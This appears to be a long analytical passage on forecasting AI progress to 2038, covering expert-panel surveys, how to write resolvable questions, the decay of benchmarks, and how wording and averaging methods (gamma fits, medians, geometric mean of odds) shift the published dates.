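Recent forecasts missed the Riemann proof too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The proof shows that a forecast dated 2040 can resolve within about a year, though one early success can't show that the panel's 60%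 was badly calibrated.

### Medicine, driving and electricity

A new medicine, unlike a proof, has to pass trials in patients before anyone can sell it. Getting from discovery to approval usually takes a decade or more, so most drugs that reach the US market shortly before 2038 will come from discoveries made before 2030. A great advance in AI in 2035 would have little effect on sales of these drugs unless it also made trials much faster.

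A quarter of LEAP's experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in less than 10% of the sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect more than half. The delay alone can't explain this gap, part of which may come from the definition. The question counts drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. Someone who expects every company to use such methods somewhere in its research could count nearly all new drugs, while someone who counts only drugs that AI proposed would count far fewer. Sales also depend heavily on a few best-selling medicines, so the 2040 share could depend partly on luck.

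The forecast for driverless taxis is about how fast the fleets grow. If their share of ride-hailing trips reaches 20% in 2030, one doubling by 2038 would make it 40% and two would make it 80%. The 2030 forecast doesn't show which is more likely.

The panel's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 imply that growth in AI's share of US electricity use will slow abruptly. The share rises from 1% to 7% in about five years, growing by nearly 50% a year. From 2030 to 2040 it grows by less than 6% a year, which gives about 11% in 2038. Some slowdown is unavoidable, since at the earlier rate AI would use all the country's electricity by 2037, but the experts expect growth to slow long before that point. The cause could be more efficient chips, a shortage of power stations or weaker demand for AI, and each would have different implications for what AI can do by 2038.

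Companionship is the only use in the table that the panel expects to grow steadily throughout. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 68% of the experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as do 67% of the public but only 51% of superforecasters.

### AI's overall importance by 2040

LEAP's question about AI's importance uses the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026 the experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, compared with about 65% for the superforecasters.

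Average answers rose only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The public's average, for example, went from 7.18 to 7.25. The level that people considered most likely changed more. Among experts who answered both times, the share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. Some 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. All of them answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

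58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Work and economic growth

Forecasts of economic growth seem modest next to the comparison with electricity. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. They asked for forecasts of the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first all things considered, then under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

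In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave a 61% chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined.

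Yet the median respondent in every group forecast that gross domestic product (GDP) would grow only 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected just 3.5%, and the experts as a whole around 4%. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2038, the US economy would grow by 22% in total at 1.7% a year, 34% at 2.5% and 51% at 3.5%. These differences matter a great deal for public finances and living standards, but none of the three paths would be unprecedented.

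Experts forecast larger effects on work. In the rapid scenario, they expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62% now, and attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists also expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by then.

AI can be widely used while economic growth stays modest. LEAP's panel forecasts that the share of work hours with generative AI will rise from 4.1% to 18% by 2030. If AI makes people 25% more productive in those hours, the extra 14 percentage points would raise total output by about 3.5%, or roughly 0.6% a year over six years. That is close to the gap between the 2.5% growth in the survey and the usual medium-run forecast. The 25% is an assumption, and the 18% may be low because LEAP showed its panel an earlier estimate of the starting level, 2%. The experts thought they were forecasting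 a ninefold rise, but from the later estimate of 4.1% it is about fourfold.

Much more capable AI would raise the productivity gain, but economists see several reasons why the economy might not keep pace. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, the population is ageing, governments may intervene, and data centres need power and equipment. Growth also tends to be limited by whatever improves most slowly. If AI makes software and legal advice very cheap, spending will shift from them to things such as care and construction, so further improvements in software will add less and less to GDP.

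This reasoning is weakest for the rapid scenario. If robots can work in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people, care and construction are no longer protected from automation, and by 2050 firms would have had twenty years to adopt the robots. Karger and colleagues cite theoretical models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most tasks it can affect are low in value or hard to automate reliably.

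Economists make fairly similar growth forecasts when they take everything into account, but their forecasts differ more when they are asked to assume rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues found that different views of how fast AI will improve explained less of the long-run disagreement than different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. Two economists could agree that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis, and even that it will outperform people at most tasks by 2030, and still disagree about how rich the United States will be in 2038.

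## How is a question about 2038 written so that it can be settled?

Economists who disagree about the United States in 2038 will find out who was right only if they write down now what would count as being right. People with strong opinions about AI seldom do this. Carlini (2024) notes in *You should forecast the future of AI* that they will say AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a human at Go, because events could refute the second claim. He poses about 30 questions that events can settle. Readers give the probability of a yes for half of them and a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer for the rest. He emails readers every January until 2030 to show how accurate their answers have been so far.

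Carlini can maintain his questions himself for five years. A question about 2038 has to remain answerable for twelve years, so its resolution criteria have to allow for the possibility that its author might move on, its data source might close or its key words might change meaning.

### The parts of a question

Complete criteria specify an event, a date, the evidence that will count, a judge, and a fallback in case the evidence is missing. Murphy and colleagues' question about the Millennium Prize Problems has all five. The event is that AI solves one of the problems or substantially helps to, and the dates are the last days of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The evidence is a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that an AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Five specialist mathematicians judge whether the help was substantial.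 A majority must agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that it probably couldn't have come about without the AI. If there are no credible reports, the fallback answer is no.

This autumn's proofs are an early test of those rules. People could argue about whether the Clay institute's cautious statements on Navier–Stokes count as a credible report of a solution. If the institute must award the prize first, the question for 2027 will resolve to no because of its two-year wait, even if mathematicians have already accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The wait hardly matters for the 2040 question. The judges could also disagree about the AI's contribution. Claude supplied key steps of the Riemann proof, but a specialist who thinks people would have found those steps within a few decades could honestly vote against.

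A fallback of "no" also lowers the probability a careful forecaster should give. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening, and a 10% chance that the evidence will be missing even if it happens, should answer 54%.

Other LEAP questions have fallbacks that require more work. For the question about driverless taxis, the institute will use the ride-hailing companies' financial reports or, failing those, the opinion of at least three outside experts. Another question is about the share of scientific papers that engage with AI, using the measure from an earlier study. If nobody has repeated that study by the end of January 2031, the institute will repeat it or pay somebody to do so. But the study's list of AI keywords isn't public, so whoever repeats the study will have to rebuild the list from a description.

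Even careful criteria can fail. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because forecasters read it in opposite ways. They consider the question about AI's overall importance in 2040 inherently subjective and will never settle it, so they gave prizes for the best explanations instead.

### Yes or no, when, or how much

A yes-or-no question with a fixed date is the easiest kind to settle, but it gives little information about timing. A forecaster who gives something a 96% chance of happening before 2040 might expect it next year or in 2039. An event that happens a week after the deadline counts the same as one that never happens.

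Asking the same question about several dates shows how the forecast changes over time, but the answers may be inconsistent. Metaculus, for example, asks about several dates whether AI will be resolving questions on the site. The crowd's forecast was 91% for 2035 and 90% for 2040, a fall that no single person could consistently believe. One explanation is that different people updated the two forecasts at different times.

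A "when will" question produces the whole curve at once, so its points are consistent with each other. Over long periods, though, the question may stay open indefinitely. If the event hasn't happened by 2038, someone has to keep watching for it. The question also has to allow for the answer "never", which is why LEAP first asks whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and only then asks when. Long-running questions are also sometimes cancelled before they are settled. One on Metaculus asked when an AI program would make better forecasts there than people do. In November 2025 the crowd's median was January 2032, with a range from February 2027 to May 2046. Metaculus has since annulled the question, so the 185 people who answered won't find out how accurate their forecasts were.

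A numerical question gives the most information. A forecaster who expected 20% and saw 18% was nearly right, but on a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 20%, the same forecast would count as a miss. However, a numerical question requires somebody to measure the same quantity in the same way in 2038, and several of LEAP's quantities have no official published figure even today. To give forecasters a starting point for driverless taxis, the institute divided Waymo's 36,000 rides a day by its own estimate of 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day, which comes to 0.27%. The categories can change too. LEAP's electricity question counts all the power used by servers specialised for AI, whatever they are running, because it is hard to tell what a server is being used for. That approximation is sensible while most servers are conventional, but if nearly every new server has AI chips by 2040, the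 measured share could rise sharply without much more use of AI.

### Two questions with very different answers

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, set by the Metaculus user Anthony (2016), is one of the longest-running questions about AI. It opened on 1 December 2016, closes to new forecasts on 1 January 2035 and resolves on 1 January 2040. By November 2025 about 2,800 people had answered, and the crowd put the probability at 96%.

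"Parity" here means that a machine passes an exam. Three expert interviewers spend two hours asking the same questions of the machine and three graduate students from top research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers may use text, images or speech, and they design the questions to favour the humans. An impartial person scores the answers without knowing who gave them. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

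Under the criteria, forecasters should assume that somebody will hold this exam before 2040, so the 96% is best read as the chance that a machine would pass if tested. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* uses the same exam with an earlier deadline. If no system passes the exam before 2030 and nobody tests a state-of-the-art system in 2029, the market's creator, who has promised not to bet, will settle the question at their own estimate of the probability that an existing system could pass. The market stood at 74%.

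Manifold's version also fixes a problem that was hard to see in 2016. The original rules let everyone use the internet and forbid consulting other people, but they don't forbid consulting other AI systems. A student in 2039 could therefore hand in a chatbot's answers to every exam question, and the machine would be competing against other machines. The later rules forbid this, and the examiner is supposed to hide AI-written answers in search results.

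For LEAP's AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria, one about performance and one about cost.

| | Metaculus parity question | LEAP's AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to do | A two-hour exam | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Whom it has to beat | Two of three graduate students | The 90th-percentile professional, at the level of 2025 |
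| Cost limit | None | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| Who decides | One scorer, who doesn't know which answers are the machine's | More than half of the LEAP panel |
| Answer | 96% before 2040 | About 20% by 2039, from the experts |

The word "every" is probably the hardest part of LEAP's definition to satisfy. A system that beat the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it did only 80% of an air-traffic controller's non-physical tasks that well. The parity exam covers three academic subjects, and AI is already strong in all of them. It also lasts only two hours, whereas many professional tasks take weeks and depend on other people. The exam is hard mainly because the interviewers may look for any weakness, even with odd puzzles that no job would involve.

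Having a panel judge the outcome lowers the probability further. Suppose an expert sees a 40% chance that a system meeting both of LEAP's criteria will be on sale by 2039, but thinks that in half of those cases most panellists won't yet have accepted that it meets them. The expert should answer 20%. Experts may therefore be considerably more confident in the technology than the published figure suggests.

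LEAP's results suggest that much of the gap comes from the criteria. The same panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, so these experts expect major intellectual achievements well before they expect AGI. But Metaculus forecasters also expect faster progress in general, and working out exactly how much each cause contributes would require one group's answers to both questions. The Metaculus forecasters also disagree among themselves. In October 2024 the median answer to Anthony's question was 97.5% and the mean was 83%, so some people must have given much lower probabilities.

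LEAP compares AI with 2025 professionals, so the standard doesn't rise as people start to work with better tools. But whoever has to settle the question in the late 2030s may find few records of how well people worked in 2025 without AI. A short description of the question can also easily end up describing a different event. In a footnote to its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute describes AGI as AI that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top" is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority of tasks" is looser than 90% of the tasks in every occupation.

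### Why benchmark scores don't last

Benchmarks give a number and need no panel, but their useful lives have been much shorter than twelve years. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved everything correctly could therefore have scored around 84%, while one that had seen the expected solutions in training could have scored higher. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. LEAP uses SWE-bench Verified in a question that compares proprietary models with models that anyone can download.

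FrontierMath, the test of research-level mathematics, has had a similar problem. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. LEAP had asked in 2025 what the best score would be on the three easier tiers at the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Murphy and colleagues foresaw that the test might change, so if anyone alters the problems, the institute will pay for an evaluation on the original set, as it stood in April 2025. The result will then match what people were asked to forecast, but the original errors will remain. Not every error changes an answer, but when one does, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. A score on the corrected set would be a better measure of mathematical ability, but it would not be the score people forecast.

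The same criteria cover contamination, where a model was trained on the test problems. The institute may then disqualify the score or adjust it, though the rules don't specify by how much. The criteria also cover the possibility that Epoch AI stops reporting results because the test has become too easy. This could well happen before 2031. When the median expert forecast a score of 75% for the end of 2030, the best model was at 19%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of a harder tier. Once scores are close to 100%, a benchmark can't distinguish AI in 2027 from AI in 2038.

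A question about 2038 could set rules now for making a test instead of naming one. Examiners would then follow those rules to write new problems in 2038. The parity exam works this way, which is a large part of why a question from 2016 still makes sense.

### Letting a panel decide

When there are no good data, the institute can use panel resolution, which settles a question by what a named group of people say when the date arrives. If nobody has measured a quantity, LEAP's panellists will estimate its value on that day. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar combined expert estimates proved accurate. Panels can also judge things that no statistic measures, such as whether AGI exists.

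A panel of experts can bias the result, though. Its members change over time, and those who forecast "no" years earlier may be reluctant to vote "yes". LEAP's rules address the first problem by fixing the mix of the panel that will judge progress in 2030: 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. If the panel no longer exists, the institute will recruit another with the same mix. To address the second problem, it plans to reward panellists in a way that encourages honest answers.

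In LEAP's most disputed question, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, compared this to an election, where a candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

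The pseudonymous writer titotal worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert thinks "rapid" is 90% likely to be the panel's most common choice if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" comes first in the vote is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

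LEAP's question was different again, because it concerned the number of votes. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and the expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The expected number of votes is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21,

which is 37% of the panel. (titotal's own figures, 20 votes and 35%, are slightly too low.) LEAP scores such estimates by their squared error, which makes this average the best answer to give. So an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance should have written 37%.

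The calculation can also be run backwards, from an expert's answer to the probability that expert gives rapid progress. If an expert assumes that 13 of the 57 panellists (23%) will choose "rapid" even when progress isn't rapid, and answers 23%, that expert must think rapid progress almost impossible. If the expert instead expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it is true and 10% when it isn't, the same answer implies a 19% chance of rapid progress. Nobody asked the experts what they assumed about their colleagues, so their probabilities can't be recovered from their answers.

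Some forecasters probably answered a different question from the one asked. The text was three and a half pages long, mostly about the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. titotal concludes that the result will always need a warning.

titotal reports three replies from the institute. First, it wants to check how accurate its panel is, and it needs a vote because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Second, it trusts the panel more than any individual. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of a stubborn man who will call progress rapid whatever happens. His own opinion is useless, but his forecast of what his colleagues will say may still be informative, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. Third, Karger said that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so the mistake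 has little effect on them. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

Karger is right that most of the report doesn't depend on this question, and titotal agrees. But the new wording corrects only the description of the answers, not any misunderstanding by the people who gave them. To fix this, titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability for each scenario, then for the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice. Events can settle only the second answer, and the difference between the two shows how much the expert trusts the panel. LEAP's AGI question of spring 2026 is clearer than the 2025 question because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but it still doesn't ask what experts themselves think about the technology.

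Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress, including the dishwasher robots, so somebody who expects less has no option to choose. The correction didn't address this. One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, pointed out that the question was about the *best* match, so slower futures count as "slow", and added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both points are fair, but together they mean that a vote for "slow" could come from somebody who expects AI to stagnate or from somebody who expects most of the progress in the scenario.

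### A question for 31 December 2038

Suppose somebody wants to know the following:

> Will AI be able to do most office jobs by 2038?

An ambiguous date is the easiest fault to fix. "By 2038" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and writing "by 31 December 2038" removes the doubt. Because testing takes time, the question can require the AI to exist by that day and give testers another six months.

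A question about "most office jobs" needs a list of those jobs. It could specify the 2025 edition of O*NET, the US government's occupational database, whose codes LEAP's employment question already uses to identify occupations. Testing hundreds of occupations would be too expensive, so the organisers could test a random sample. If AI can do 60% of the occupations on the list, there is still about a 24% chance that it can do no more than half of a sample of 20, which would give the wrong answer. With a sample of 60, that chance falls to about 7%.

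A question about what AI will "be able to do" needs a human standard, which has to be set well before 2038. The organisers could pay professionals in 2027 to complete typical assignments without AI, then store the results securely. They would have to keep the assignments and even the list of occupations secret, or companies could train their models on them. If ten professionals in each of 60 occupations worked a 40-hour week, they would work 24,000 hours in total, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed $60 an hour.

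The question also needs a rule for which AI systems count. It should set a price limit, because a system that costs a thousand times as much as a person would change little. A government might ban the sale of a system that can do the work, but the question is about ability, so a system should count if its developer submits it for testing, even if nobody can buy it. A system that a company keeps secret can't count, because nobody could check it.

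The draft still has no judge. Practitioners in each occupation can compare the AI's work with the archived work, provided they don't know which is which. The draft also has no fallback, and the test could easily fail to take place if the organisers close down or the archive leaks. Settling the question as "no" by default would penalise forecasters for the organisers' failure. It would be better to have a panel decide the answer, provided its members have made no forecast on the question themselves. If the panel can't meet, the question should be annulled.

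One fault is too expensive to repair. A week's assignment leaves out the work that takes months of dealing with clients and colleagues, which may be the last part that AI learns. Assignments of three months would raise the cost of the human work alone to nearly $19 million. Without that money, the honest course is to change the event and stop calling it "office jobs":

> On 31 December 2038, will there be an AI system that can do week-long assignments from most US office occupations as well as people did in 2027? In 2027 a custodian draws 60 occupations at random from the mainly non-physical ones in the 2025 edition of O*NET. In each occupation, ten professionals each complete a different assignment of up to 40 hours without using AI. The custodian keeps the occupations, assignments and results secret. From January to June 2039, testers give the assignments to AI systems that existed on 31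 December 2038 and that are on sale or submitted by their developers. A system gets no human help and may cost no more than the professional's fee, adjusted for inflation. For each assignment, three practitioners compare the two results without knowing which is the AI's. A system passes an occupation if, in at least five of the ten assignments, most of the practitioners rate its work at least as good as the professional's. The answer is yes if a single system passes at least 31 occupations, and otherwise no. If the test has not taken place by 30 June 2039, 15 specialists who have never forecast this question vote by 31 December 2039 on whether any system would have passed, and the majority decides. If fewer than ten vote, or the vote is tied, the question is annulled.

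## How much do wording and averaging change the answer?

Careful resolution criteria define what will count as a yes in 2038, but not how to word the question for forecasters or how to combine hundreds of answers into one number. Either choice can move the published date by decades. The best evidence comes from ESPAI, in which AI Impacts asks about the same milestone in several ways and randomly assigns the versions to respondents. A large gap between two groups' answers therefore almost certainly comes from differences in the questions rather than in the people. The 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers, is the best documented.

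### Every task or every occupation

That round produced the 50% dates of 2047 for HLMI, which concerns all tasks, and 2116 for FAOL, which concerns all occupations. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, but its 50% date was 69 years later.

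The gap is already there in the raw answers, before anybody has averaged them. These are the medians that Tom Adamczewski lists in his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts:

| Median answer in 2023 | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
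| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

Every round has produced the same pattern. The gap between the two 50% dates was 75 years in 2016, more than a century in 2022, and 56 years in the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives 100 years as the first survey's median time to a 50% chance of full automation of labour.

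*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations without choosing between them. One is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who fears a war or an economic collapse would give a later date for occupations. But this can't account for much of the gap. To lower a 30% chance to 2%, researchers would have to consider a disruption about 93% likely within 20 years, even if it ruled out automation completely.

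The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the researchers gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. After this they could hardly choose an early date for all jobs. Nobody asked the other group to think of the hardest task, so some of them may have pictured typical tasks, although the definition says "every". If so, the occupation answers are more considered and 2047 is too early. But respondents who picture a surgeon may also think of licences and nervous patients, which affect adoption, and that would make 2116 too late. AI Impacts could learn more by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before they give a date for HLMI.

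Researchers may also not see the two milestones as closely connected. Someone might think a machine could beat people at each task separately but still be unable to combine the tasks into a job. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the result absurd if people mean it, because machines would do everything better than humans, including AI research, and the world would then wait several generations before the last occupation could be automated. However, AI Impacts often gives variants of a question to separate random groups, and if it did so here, few individuals may believe in that long wait. Each group could have a consistent picture of the future, which would have been different if it had been asked the other group's question.

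For a third question in the same survey, researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date for tasks, because one area of AI should reach human level before AI can do everything.

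Reviewers sometimes make the gap look less strange than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as a framing effect, a change in the answers caused by how the question is asked. But it describes HLMI as machines that can do *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, and under that definition a much earlier date for HLMI would be reasonable.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

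AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person used one form throughout the survey. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so both halves should have had about the same beliefs, but the people who gave probabilities forecast systematically later dates.

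People asked to name a year expected machines to be able to do a retail salesperson's job sooner than people asked for probabilities did. The median probability given for 2043 was 50%. If the form of the question made no difference, about half of those naming years would have chosen 2043 or later for a 50% chance, but only about 15% did. The median probability for 2073 was 90%, while more than 85% of those naming years expected a 90% chance before then. For HLMI, the 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for those who gave probabilities.

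*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* doesn't explain the effect. Perhaps a list of periods that runs to 50 years makes slow progress seem normal, while "When will there be a 50% chance?" leads people to name a year they can easily imagine. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Researchers could find out by comparing the two groups on many milestones whose dates are already known, but the form that works better for laundry-folding robots might not work better for HLMI. The published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines both groups' answers and falls between them.

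The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports the gap between tasks and occupations but gives no figures for this effect.

The end of 2038 was about 15 years away when the 2023 respondents answered. Straight lines between their median answers give a rough probability for that date under each combination of wordings:

| 2023 respondents' chance by the end of 2038 (arithmetic) | All tasks | All occupations |
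|---|---|---|
| People who named years | 37% | Under 10% |
| People who gave probabilities | 20% | 1% |

### From three answers to a curve

Nobody in the survey answered a question about 2038, so these figures assume a straight line. AI Impacts instead fills the gaps between each person's answers with a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, shape and scale. Each curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, then rises and levels off towards 100%.

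A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These are three points on that person's cumulative distribution. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can always go through two of the points but usually not all three. In this case, a curve with a shape of 1.5 that passes through the 50% point comes close to the other two, giving 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50. At 15 years it gives 38%, almost the same as the straight line.

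Other people's answers fit much less well. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1, so someone with real doubts seems practically certain.

Adamczewski traces such errors to the way the software chooses the curve. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities *p* and the fitted ones *q*:

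Σ (*p* − *q*)².

On this measure, fitting 80% to somebody who said 90% is as bad as fitting 99.98%, because both miss by ten percentage points. He recommends the *log loss* instead:

−Σ [*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log (1 − *q*)].

The extra penalty over a perfect fit is then about 14 times as large for 99.98% as for 80%. That is more sensible, because someone who says 90% means there is a one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

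More than 15% of the individual fits were extremely poor, but when Adamczewski replaced them with curves that pass exactly through every answer, the combined forecast hardly changed. He doesn't fully understand why, though it must help that most of the original fits were acceptable. He made the exact curves with software he developed. Its details are proprietary, but he published the fitted results, and the combined forecast is nearly the same without them. How well the curves fit matters mainly to someone who wants to know what a particular respondent believed.

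### Combining the curves

The next step has a much larger effect. For each year, AI Impacts reads the probability off every respondent's curve and publishes the mean. It could also have used the median, or a third average that some statisticians recommend, the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9 and 1% to odds of 1/99. To combine two forecasts, multiply their odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability:

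√(1/9 × 1/99) = 0.0335, and 0.0335 ÷ 1.0335 = 3.2%.

The first two rows below are Adamczewski's examples, with the median added. The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so the last two rows add a third forecaster.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 1%, 10% and 60% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
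| 0.1%, 10% and 60% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |

When one forecaster lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the mean barely changes, and with three people the median doesn't change at all. The geometric mean of odds falls by half or more. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good reasons for such a low number, but harmful if they typed it carelessly. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thought.

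Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds for his main result. He could have replaced extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off. If every probability below 10% becomes 10%, and everything above 90% becomes 90%, the geometric mean of odds is roughly equal to the ordinary mean. So in this survey, taking the mean has about the same effect as capping everyone's confidence at 90%. Adamczewski considers that too distrustful, since respondents were asked for years at the 10% and 90% levels.

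Averaging the years instead of the probabilities also fails, because a few people entered enormous numbers. The median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

The median avoids these problems, and it gives the same curve whether you take the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. But it can hide the views of a large minority. When respondents were asked about all occupations within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12%, because most people thought it almost impossible but some gave it a substantial chance. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves fall into two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so no average describes them well.

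For early dates such as 2038, the mean probability is usually higher than the median. The order reverses for distant dates, because most people are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived and the remaining doubters pull the mean down. A curve of medians is therefore steeper than a curve of means, and it makes the group look more confident about the timing.

### The 2023 answers, analysed again

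Adamczewski's own version combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, uses the exact curves and takes the median. The result differs greatly from both of the curves that AI Impacts' earlier method produces from the same answers:

| Curve | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
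| Both combined, Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(For occupations, the survey paper gives 2116 as the 50% date, slightly later than the date in his table.)

With the pessimistic answers about occupations added, the 50% date is 26 years later than the one for tasks, but the 80% date is earlier than on either of the other curves because the median is steeper. For 2038, the new curve gives a probability below 20%, compared with about a third on the published curve for tasks.

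He argues for combining the two questions because people will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and if there are two, they can pick the one that suits them. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers never hear about 2116, the date for occupations.

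The objection to the 2073 figure is that nobody was asked the combined question it is based on. If the two groups understood their questions differently, a blend of their answers describes neither group's view, and a different weighting would give a different year. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already blends answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities, although those differ systematically too. His point about consistency is fair, but it could equally be a reason to publish all four sets of answers separately. He is only moderately confident that combining tasks and occupations is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

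He is much more certain that a chart should show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1% and another quarter above 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the earlier charts shows only how precisely the survey measured the mean. It became thinner in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

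### Doubt within one person and disagreement between people

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues ask experts for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for many quantities. They combine these into *pooled distributions*, which reflect both each expert's own uncertainty and the differences between experts. A pooled distribution shows the full range of outcomes that the average expert predicts.

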